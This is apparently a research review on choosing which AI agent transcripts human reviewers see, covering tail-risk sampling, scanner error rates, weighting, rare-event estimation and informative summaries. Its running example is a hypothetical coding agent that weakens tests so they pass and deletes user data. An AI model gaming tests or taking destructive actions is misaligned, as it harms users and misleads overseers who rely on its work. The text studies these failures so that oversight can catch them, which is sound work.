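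For the coding agent, we use the invented losses from the section on scenario reduction, but leave out rejection, which loses three hours on every run. With full permissions, the worst 1% of runs are the 20 deletions, at 1,000 hours each, and 80 weakened tests, at 5 hours each, for an average of 204 hours. Without permission to delete files, the worst 1% are all weakened tests, at 5.5 hours each. All 480 weakened tests tie, so the risk region consists of those and the 20 deletions. The selector can merge the other 9,500 runs into one fix without changing either average.

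Fairbrother and colleagues build such a set by aggregation sampling. The algorithm draws outcomes at random, keeps those in the risk region and merges the rest, until it has kept as many as the user wants. If the region has probability r, keeping n outcomes takes n/r draws on average. Collecting nine runs from the coding agent's risk region takes about 180 draws, so nine runs and one merged example carry as much information about the tail as 180 random runs. The nine runs would still include a deletion only 31% of the time, because deletions make up only 4% of the region.

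The region shrinks when fewer decisions are open or the tail is defined more narrowly. If the reviewer wants to know only how bad the worst 0.1% of runs would be with full permissions, the region contains only the 20 deletions.

Merging hides differences among the merged runs. The original method replaces the merged outcomes with their average. Transcripts can't be averaged, but the theorem allows any real run from outside the region to be used instead. If that run is a fix with a weight of 95%, the reviewer learns nothing about the 1,300 honest failures. Fairbrother and colleagues note that merging generally preserves only tail risk, and suggest using several clustered examples for the merged part when other statistics matter.

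Finding the region is harder. The three mathematicians could derive it for some financial problems because they had a formula for the losses. In a companion paper, *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2018), they examine what happens when the region is only approximate. Including too much is safe but uses up places in the selection. If the region leaves out part of the tail, then under mild conditions the estimated tail risk can only be too low. For example, if a selector mistakes six of the deletions for fixes and merges them, the estimated average loss in the worst 1% of runs with full permissions falls from 204 hours to 144.

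### How well scanners recognise rare behaviour

There is no known formula for measuring the harm in a transcript, so a scanner has to estimate it before anyone reads the run. Experiments are needed to find out how often scanners succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) notes that no earlier benchmark had measured whether models can locate failures in long, realistic trajectories.

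Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested scanners on the closely related problem of finding flaws in the tests that developers give to agents, such as a task whose answer is in a file the agent can open. They wrote four scanner prompts and ran each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They developed the prompts on one set of transcripts, then applied them unchanged to another. People then graded a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects the result), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a violation.

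Sensitivity is the share of violations that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it leaves unflagged.

| What the scanner looked for | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Tasks open to guessing | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
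| Broken tools | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

A scanner for deletions might do better or worse than the one in the first row, but that row's figures can be applied to the coding agent. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the scanner flags 14 of the 20 deletions. With a specificity of 0.84, it also flags 16% of the other 9,980 runs, or 1,597. Fewer than 1% of the 1,611 flagged runs are therefore deletions. Ten random draws from the whole pool include a deletion 2% of the time. Drawing from the flagged runs raises this to 8%, but a reviewer who reads ten of them will still usually see only false alarms.

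Scanners also make more errors on some kinds of case than on others. In a benchmark where simulated customers talk to an agent, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary customer messages for leaked answers. In another, which asks agents to break into websites, the scanners flagged nearly every run for access to the answer, because looking for hidden information was part of the task. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends estimating a judge's error rates separately for each kind of case, since a single pair of rates mixes easy cases with hard ones.

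The true sensitivities may be lower than those in the table. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards it, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that people may have missed violations too. But Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners, and they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do.

They also calculated how many transcripts somebody must check to rule out a given violation rate. If a grader notices a share s of violations, a transcript from a pool with violation rate p produces a confirmed violation with probability p·s. The formula for clean draws then needs p·s in place of p:

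n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p·s).

Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts with a perfect grader, about 75 with a person who notices 80% of violations, and about 120 with a scanner that detects half. These figures assume that people check every apparent violation, so false alarms aren't counted as violations. To rule out the coding agent's deletion rate of 0.2%, a person who notices 80% of violations would need 1,871 clean transcripts, compared with 1,497 for a perfect grader.

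Sensitivity is much harder to measure because only true violations can be used to estimate it. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 verified violations are needed to estimate a sensitivity of 0.85 to within 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten has a violation, finding 100 means screening about 1,000 transcripts. The researchers found it difficult to reach 100 even after deliberately grading many flagged transcripts, so their sensitivity estimates are uncertain. For access to the answer, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.84.

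At the coding agent's deletion rate, collecting 100 verified deletions would take about 50,000 runs. The pool of 10,000 runs contains only 20. Even if somebody read every run and found that the scanner had caught 14 of the 20 deletions, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

Mohl and colleagues planted artificial violations to get more positives while developing the scanners. But when they gave models the answer, the models often did the task honestly anyway, sometimes failing it. When they told the model to reveal that it had the answer, the scanners nearly always flagged the run, but such cases are much less realistic. A scanner that catches every planted deletion may therefore still miss real ones that are harder to detect.

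### Drawing from flagged and unflagged runs

Ranking the flagged runs by severity makes better use of the reviewer's time than drawing from them at random. Suppose a stricter check, such as a program that looks for deleted paths outside temporary folders, keeps 13 of the 14 flagged deletions and 2% of the false alarms. Ten runs drawn at random from the 45 that remain would include a deletion 98% of the time. There is some evidence that such rankings can work, since Mohl and colleagues' scanners were, with few exceptions, more likely to flag the transcripts that people graded as more severe.

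The stricter check should differ from the first one as much as possible. In scans for broken tools, two runs of the same GPT-5.4 scanner agreed far more closely than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 did, so repeating the first check would probably reproduce many of its mistakes. In scans for access to the answer, counting a flag from either model raised sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.75 and lowered specificity from 0.84 to 0.80.

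However good the ranking is, it can't recover the six deletions that the scanner never flagged. To learn whether such misses exist, someone has to read unflagged runs as well. A selector can sample the two groups at different rates and correct for the difference with weights, a technique that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. If run i has a known chance π_i of entering the sample (its inclusion probability) and y_i is any quantity of interest, the estimated total over the pool is

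Σ y_i / π_i,

summed over the sampled runs. A run with a one in 16 chance of selection counts as 16 runs. Averaged over many samples, the estimate equals the true total, because each run contributes y_i/π_i with probability π_i, which averages to y_i. This works only if every run has some chance of selection. A run that the selector picks with certainty, because it tops the severity ranking, has a weight of one run and represents only itself. Sensitivity sampling uses the same correction.

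In the study, the weighting correction lowered GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity from 84% to 70%. GPT-5.4 had flagged 52 of the 62 transcripts in which graders confirmed access to the answer. But the graders had read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each violation it missed represented more transcripts than each one it caught.

For the coding agent, suppose people grade 100 of the 1,611 flagged runs and 100 of the 8,389 unflagged ones. Each graded flagged run then counts as 16.1 runs and each graded unflagged run as 83.9. If they find one deletion among the flagged runs and none among the unflagged ones, they estimate 16 deletions in the pool, close to the true 20. If they also find one among the unflagged runs, which happens about 7% of the time, the estimate rises to 100.

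This design finds at least one deletion 62% of the time, compared with 33% for 200 random draws from the whole pool. But it barely improves the estimate of how many deletions there are. The standard deviation falls only from 31 to 27, and about 70% of the remaining variance comes from the six deletions that the scanner missed. Splitting the 200 readings to minimise the variance would put about 120 in the unflagged group, but this is only slightly better than an equal split. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also reports a limited gain. Reviewing two groups at different rates saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews when an automatic judge predicted human ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

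With only ten readings, the weights are too large for counting deletions. If the reviewer reads five runs from each group, a single deletion among the flagged five counts as 322. The reviewer learns little about the scanner from five clean runs in the unflagged group, and even after 300 clean readings, the scanner could still have missed about 80 deletions, at 95% confidence. It therefore seems better to estimate frequencies from a larger graded sample, print them beside the examples, and use most of the ten places for runs worth reading in full.

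### Repeated attempts at one task

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, but developers usually have agents attempt the same tasks many times, and whether a run succeeds often depends more on the task than on chance. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks; the rest comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025).

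If each task has m attempts, n runs provide about as much information on the average result as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. This is the effective sample size. When ρ is 0 it equals n, and when ρ is 1 it equals the number of tasks. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report 520 runs on 13 tasks in a computer terminal, about 40 attempts per task, with a correlation of 0.43. The divisor is 17.6, so the 520 runs are worth about 30. Further attempts would add almost nothing, because the effective number of runs per task can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 here.

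Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task can make a guarantee fail. Gan and colleagues studied how many agent runs an automatic judge can mark as successes or failures without human help while keeping its error rate within a stated budget. On one set of web tasks with a correlation of 0.80, the judge decided 98% of the runs under the standard method. Its error rate was supposed to exceed the 20% budget at most 5% of the time, but did so 17.5% of the time when the researchers resampled whole tasks. They recommend drawing whole tasks with replacement, recomputing the error each time, and using the spread of the results to set the limit. In simulations, the error rate under this method exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks.

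In the earlier case, all 20 deletions come from one badly configured repository. If the pool consists of 50 attempts at each of 200 bug reports, and only one report concerns that repository, then one task in 200 led to deletions. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks is 0.013% to 2.8%. If the agent deletes data in 40% of its attempts at each such task, as it did here, the overall deletion rate is between 0.005% and 1.1%, a much wider range than the 0.12% to 0.31% for independent runs.

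The same problem affects selections. If the ten examples are five attempts at each of two tasks and ρ is 0.43, they provide about as much information as 3.7 independent runs. If all ten are clean, they rule out a violation rate above roughly 56%, whereas ten clean independent runs would rule out a rate above roughly 26%. The selector can avoid this by drawing tasks first and then showing one attempt at each.

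Reports should also state whether they count tasks or runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published safety test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts led to at least one failure, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response because the developer didn't report how many responses failed.

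The formula applies to scanners too. In the experiments in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), asking a language model to judge the same answer ten times gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements.

### Behaviour that is too rare for the pool

If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, a pool of 10,000 independent runs has only a 9.5% chance of containing an example. A company that runs the agent 1,000 times a day should expect one such disaster about every hundred days. A selection can only include behaviour that is in the pool, so the developer has to generate more evidence.

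Sampling a model repeatedly can reveal harmful behaviour that its most likely answer does not show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several language models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

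Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct the frequencies. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers in 50 of 500 samples, and each of those answers is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

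These were single answers, and long agent runs are harder because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control this by adjusting the model's parameters step by step while monitoring how uneven the weights become. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from GPT-2 gave estimates typically within a factor of 16 in 95% of repetitions. But their two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of short texts, so it isn't clear that the method would work on an agent's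 runs.

Importance sampling also produces transcripts from an altered model. These can help estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but a reviewer shouldn't read them as records of what the agent did.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model. Its algorithm pauses many answers partway, copies those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the total the same. Imagine 100 partial runs of the coding agent, each with a weight of 1%, of which two seem to be heading towards deleting data. The algorithm continues 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.04%, and 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 1.96%. If five of the 50 copies delete data and none of the other runs do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.04%,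 or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the algorithm groups the partial answers, although poor grouping makes it less precise. The method also suits human review because the original model actually produced every finished run. The published experiments cover only generated text, and using the method on an agent would require saving and restoring the whole computer environment at each pause.

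Developers can also look for failures deliberately. *ProbeAgent* (2026), for example, uses explanations of an agent's past failures to construct new tasks that may provoke more of them. The resulting examples show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how often real users would set such a task. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that deliberate searches can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice and miss other behaviour by looking in the wrong place. If a selection includes a run from a deliberate search, that run should have no weight, and the reviewer should know where it came from.

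Jones and colleagues propose extrapolation instead. They estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour to each of several hundred queries, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a larger number of queries. On this curve, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in a thousand has 0.1%, the negative natural logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 5.2 and then 3.9, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 2%.

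In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and because it relies on ten values, it is sensitive to which queries the test includes. The experiments covered single answers and multiple-choice questions, not long agent runs. Repeated attempts at each bug report add little to an estimate of the average, but applying this method to the coding agent would require many of them to estimate each report's deletion probability.

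A forecast gives the reviewer a number but no transcript. A selector who has neither forecasts nor further runs can still state an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that doesn't appear in the pool. If a behaviour is absent from 10,000 independent runs, its rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence, assuming that the scanner or a reader would have noticed it. If those runs are 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks and the behaviour depends on the task, the selector can conclude only that fewer than 1.5% of tasks provoke it.

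## Choosing examples for what they teach the reviewer

Severity is one reason to show a reviewer an atypical run. Another is that the run reveals how the agent would behave in situations the selection leaves out. A selection is representative if it contains each kind of run in about the same proportion as the pool. It can be informative even if its runs are unusual, as long as reading it helps people predict the agent's behaviour, find its faults or choose between two agents.

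The idea of an informative selection comes mainly from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Since 2018, researchers have selected short clips of such agents playing games or driving, shown them to people, and measured what the people learned. The theorems about transport distance and kernels describe only the selection itself, not its effect on the people who view it.

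### Moments when a mistake would be costly

Much of what an agent does teaches a viewer very little, such as an hour that a self-driving car spends stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore look for states in which the choice of action matters. They use the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the agent's own estimate of the future reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

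I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the most important states it has met so far, each with the steps just before and after it. In the experiments, it kept five clips of 40 steps from 50 simulated games.

Suppose the coding agent has fixed a bug and can now delete its temporary folder, leave the folder alone or delete the user's records, with values of 0, −1 and −1,000. The importance is 1,000 whichever action the agent takes. The method selects situations in which a mistake would do serious harm, so it would select both runs in the deletion pair. Since harmless clean-ups are probably far more common than deletions of records, most of the clips would show the agent acting correctly.

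Amir and Amir acknowledge that this measure may not suit agents with many possible actions, because an agent may never consider the worst one. An agent with a command line could delete the user's records at almost any moment, so nearly every step would look important. Later work uses other gaps, which can reverse the ranking of steps by importance. The table compares the clean-up with an invented state in which only one of three actions is any good.

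| Values of the three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −1,000 | 1,000 | 334 | 1 |
| 0, −50, −50 | 50 | 33 | 50 |

All three measures also rely on the agent's own estimates, and a poor agent may not recognise a dangerous situation.

The most important states are often alike, so Amir and Amir added a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

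They tested both versions with agents trained on the game Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 or 2,000 rounds. Participants watched clips of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 rounds of training. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, apparently because it took more risks early on.

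In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 rounds. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips chose better than people who saw random clips but were no more confident, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a selection has worked.

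*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with neural networks trained to play Ms. Pac-Man under different rewards. For example, one agent earned reward only for eating power pills, and another lost reward whenever a ghost caught it. Huber and colleagues divided 133 people into four groups. Two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw random ones, and one group of each kind also saw heat maps of what the agent was attending to.

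Without heat maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips picked the better agent in 2.1 of three pairs on average, compared with 1.63 for random clips. Guessing would give 1.5. They also scored higher, 2.5 against 1.5, when asked which objects mattered to each agent's strategy. Adding heat maps did not significantly improve results, and among people who had them, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in choosing between agents was not significant.

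People therefore learned almost nothing from five random clips about which agent was better, even though random sampling is the standard way to get representative examples. However, they could have told at once from the average scores, which the researchers withheld to use as an answer key. A reviewer who has reliable scores needs examples for questions they can't answer from the scores.

### Knowing when to take control

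In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted people to know when to take over from a robot. They define a critical state in two ways. A state is critical under the first definition if the entropy (randomness) of the policy's choice of action falls below a threshold. It is critical under the second if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by some threshold. They trained their policies to act as randomly as possible while still collecting reward, so that the policies would act less randomly only where the choice mattered.

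Their first study used the game Pong to test which errors people notice, with 72 people divided into six groups. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, each with at most one kind of error, and the sixth learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Trust fell sharply when the policy took a wrong action in a critical state, but not significantly when the set lacked a state that should have been critical. If reviewers of transcripts respond similarly, they will react to a run in which the agent deletes data, but may not notice that no run shows it asking before a risky step.

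In the second study, Huang and colleagues had almost the same task as a selector with ten places. They recorded 10,000 steps from each of two driving policies, kept the most critical 10%, sorted those into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each cluster. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw the critical states, random states or a minute of driving, then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

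Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings were higher for the better policy, but not significantly. They were also less willing than the other two groups to take control from either policy. So the examples helped people tell the policies apart, but may also have increased trust in a policy that did not deserve it.

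### Predicting what the viewer will infer

A selector can also start from the viewer. In machine teaching, the selector assumes a model of how someone learns from examples, then picks the examples from which such a learner would learn most. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose a set T of k states, each with the agent's action, to maximise

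ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π* is the agent's real policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer who reasons according to model M would reconstruct from T, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

They compare two models of how a viewer predicts the agent's behaviour. In the first, the viewer infers a goal from the examples and works out what an agent with that goal would do in other situations. In the second, an imitation model, the viewer predicts that the agent will do what it did in the most similar example.

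For a viewer who infers goals, a good example rules out goals that the other examples leave open. Suppose the viewer wonders whether the coding agent wants to fix bugs or just to make tests pass. All 8,200 honest fixes fit both goals, so showing more of them doesn't help. A single weakened test is evidence against the goal of fixing bugs. An honest failure is evidence against the goal of just making tests pass, at least if the agent could have weakened the test in that run too. Neither goal fits both of these examples. The method assumes that the agent acts optimally for one goal, and an agent that is honest in some runs and dishonest in others may not have a single goal.

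For a viewer who learns by imitation, the examples should instead cover the kinds of situation in which the agent acts differently. Choosing them this way requires a measure of similarity, as scenario reduction does.

In computer simulations, matching the examples to the viewer usually mattered. On the test questions for a grid of coloured tiles, simulated viewers correctly predicted 78–100% of the agent's actions from examples meant for them and 11–22% from examples meant for the other kind of viewer, compared with 20% for guessing.

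Lage and colleagues then showed the examples to 147 people, each of whom predicted nine actions. Some saw the agent move around the coloured grid, while others saw it choose treatments in an HIV simulator, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised.

| | HIV simulator | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| People who described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring a goal | one person | 27% |
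| Correct, with examples for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| Correct, with examples for goal-inferrers | 33% | 37% |
| Correct by guessing | 25% | 20% |

Matching helped in the HIV task, where nearly everyone who described a clear method was imitating. In the grid task, the choice of examples made no difference, but how people reasoned seemed to matter. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and those who described imitating got 27%, although these groups had only 20 and 11 people.

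Lage and colleagues suggest that people may imitate more in unfamiliar domains. If that holds for transcripts, an experienced programmer and a regulator with no programming background may need different examples of the same coding agent. The selector could test this by asking a few people from each group to predict what the agent will do in runs they haven't seen.

### Showing where two agents disagree

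Reviewers often have to decide whether a new version of an agent should replace an old one. Summarising each agent separately may be nearly useless for this, because good agents tend to treat the same situations as important and handle them the same way. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) instead looks for states where the two agents choose different actions.

Their algorithm runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. If the two agents' actions differ, it lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, records the state it reaches, and returns to the point of disagreement. It then scores the disagreement by the difference in value between the states the two agents reach. Each state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates, after the estimates are put on a common scale. A disagreement about which side to pass a lorry on would score close to zero if the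 car ended up in the same place either way. Finally, the agents swap roles, because the agent in control determines which situations arise.

In the first experiment, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two about 50,000 and 55,000. In all three pairs, people who saw the disagreements identified the better player significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a single clip in which its frog leaps back and forth between logs.

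The second experiment asked 45 people which of two highway drivers showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance. The disagreement clips did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the driver that kept its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other driver had learned to prefer. In another comparison, a similar coincidence hurt the disagreement clips, though not significantly. With only five clips, each one is a fifth of what the viewer knows about the agent, so a selector should check what a stranger would conclude from each.

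Applying this method to two versions of a coding agent would mean restarting the new version from points within the old version's runs. That requires saved copies of the computer environment, and the need for these copies also limits weighted ensemble sampling. Because language models choose their actions partly at random, the selector would have to repeat each restart to tell a real disagreement from chance.

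### Written summaries and language-model agents

A description in words can cover more runs than a few clips can. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 runs of an agent into text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the agent's behaviour. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people, using agents that had to find a key and unlock a door.

Of these people, 75.5% preferred the written summary. But when they matched summaries to the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of the three questions. On one question, people with the written summary were significantly more confident. Six graduate students who had watched the agents confirmed about 82% of the summaries' points, counting partial matches as half. All the students who judged one agent rejected a claim that it frequently checked for walls. A reviewer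 can use such a summary to decide what to look for, but would need the runs themselves as evidence.

A similar gap between confidence and accuracy appears with language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

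HIGHLIGHTS is difficult to apply to language-model agents because they usually come without Q-values for their actions, so a selector needs another way to find the steps that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses people's objections. One part of its benchmark has 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. A monitor, itself a language model, reads the session up to that point and must identify the decision the user should check. Organising the evidence by behaviour before the monitor read it improved results for most of the eight models tested. The experiments used monitors rather than human readers, although the paper also describes five real research tasks in which people used the method.

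Other work helps the selector discover which behaviours there are to show. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has language models read an agent's runs and list recurring behaviours. Across six collections, the lists included 73–91% of the kinds of failure that people had identified, and some that people had missed. A selector could then show one run of each kind. *Hodoscope* (2026) ranks actions for human review without any list of misbehaviours, and measures success by how many actions a person must check before finding a real problem.

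These results show that software can find behaviour worth a reviewer's attention, but not that people who read the chosen runs understand the agent better. No one seems to have run an experiment like Amir and Amir's on language-model agents yet, in which people read a few transcripts chosen in different ways and then predict what the agent will do or pick the better of two agents.

### What annotators found in 300 agent runs

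The closest substitute is to ask experts whether the chosen runs are useful. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compared three ways to pick 100 runs from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The first picked runs at random, and the second kept only conversations with at least ten customer messages. The third used signals that simple rules can detect without a language model, such as a customer rephrasing a request, an agent repeating the same tool call, a failed action or a word of thanks.

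Three annotators judged all 300 trajectories without knowing how each had been chosen. They counted a trajectory as informative if it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea about how to improve the agent. The table uses majority votes.

| | Random draw | Length filter | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative runs, out of 100 | 54 | 74 | 82 |
| Failed runs, out of 100 | 37 | 70 | 52 |
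| Informative share of failed runs | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Informative share of successful runs | 41% | 50% | 67% |
| Informative share if 37% of runs had failed | 54% | 63% | 78% |

Signals clearly beat the random draw, but their overall lead over the length filter could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The last row is stronger evidence for signals. The length filter does well largely because it picks failures, which are usually informative anyway, while signals also find informative successful runs. A conversation may also be long just because the task is hard. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 coding trajectories in which the link between length and failure reversed after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

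The annotators agreed only moderately on which runs were informative, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.48 (on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). When all three considered a run informative, they agreed much better on the main reason, with an AC1 of 0.83. Chen and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly disagreed about how informative a run had to be to count. The annotators were also judging what would be informative to a developer, and a run that suggests how to improve an agent may not help someone decide whether to deploy it.

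In the same data, a reviewer who mistook an informative selection for a typical one would overestimate how often the agent fails. Failures make up 52% of the signal set and 70% of the runs chosen by the length filter, while the random draw gives an estimate of 37% for the whole pool, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 47%. Keeping only the runs that the annotators found informative raises the signal set's failure rate further, to 61% (50 of 82 runs).

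Successful runs in the signal set are unusual too. Of its 82 informative runs, annotators picked out 80 mainly for a problem with the agent's actions or conversation, and two as examples of good work. The random draw had 54 runs with such a problem. A reader of the signal set would therefore think these problems affect about 80% of runs instead of about 54%.

Weights correct only part of this bias. If each failed run in the signal set counts as 0.71 runs and each successful one as 1.31, the failure rate returns to 37%. But the share of informative runs falls only to 78%, far above 54%, because the signals select unusual runs more often among both successes and failures. The Horvitz–Thompson correction fails if the selector always takes the highest-scoring runs, because most runs then have no chance of selection.

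Signals of this kind can also miss what a safety reviewer needs. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals won't detect a run that goes smoothly but ends with a wrong result. When the coding agent weakens a test, the tests pass and the user may well thank it, so the only signal might be one for satisfaction. Chen and colleagues recommend combining signals with checks on the outcome.

### Which kind of selection to use

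Informative examples suit questions about what the agent does in particular circumstances. A developer who wants to fix the coding agent learns more from seeing it weaken a test in three different ways than from seeing eight ordinary fixes. So does a supervisor who wants to know when to step in, or someone deciding which permissions to withhold.

Representative examples suit questions about what the agent usually does or how often it does something. A manager may want to know whether the agent's ordinary fixes are readable, or how much correction they need. The manager would learn little about this from runs chosen for their problems, even though ordinary fixes make up 82% of the pool. Ten runs are too few to estimate the frequency of any one behaviour, however they are chosen, and a count over the whole pool or a large graded sample is better.

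A reviewer often has both kinds of question, and a selection can include both kinds of run as long as each is labelled with how it was chosen. A failed run drawn at random is evidence about the failure rate, but one found by searching for failures shows only what a failure looks like. Suppose five of the ten runs are random draws from the customer-service pool and five come from the length filter. On average, 5.35 of the ten will be failures, and a reviewer who doesn't know which runs are which can't infer the pool's 37% failure rate from that.

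Amir and Amir recommend that summaries show how likely each situation is, because their participants sometimes justified a choice by a single event. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in agents' runs, gives the measured prevalence of each pattern beside quotations from at least eight runs. It marks its confidence as low if it compared fewer than 20 runs. MMD-critic separates prototypes from criticisms, which shows viewers which cases are typical but not how common the others are.

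For the coding agent, the label on a randomly drawn run could read "one of five runs drawn at random from 10,000". The label on a run with a deletion could read "chosen because the agent deleted user data, which a full check found in 20 of 10,000 runs". If the only check for deletions was a scanner, the label should instead give the number of runs the scanner flagged and its estimated sensitivity.

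## When the selector or the agent has an interest in the outcome

A label such as "one of five runs drawn at random from 10,000" helps a reviewer only if it is true. The developer usually owns the records, selects the examples and writes the labels. It also wants permission to deploy the agent, so it may choose flattering runs. A team can also distort the selection without meaning to deceive anyone. If it tunes its selection method until a score such as the MMD looks good, the score may stop measuring how well the examples represent the pool. The agent is another source of distortion, because it writes much of the text that embeddings and scanners compare.

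### Ten clean runs, chosen or drawn

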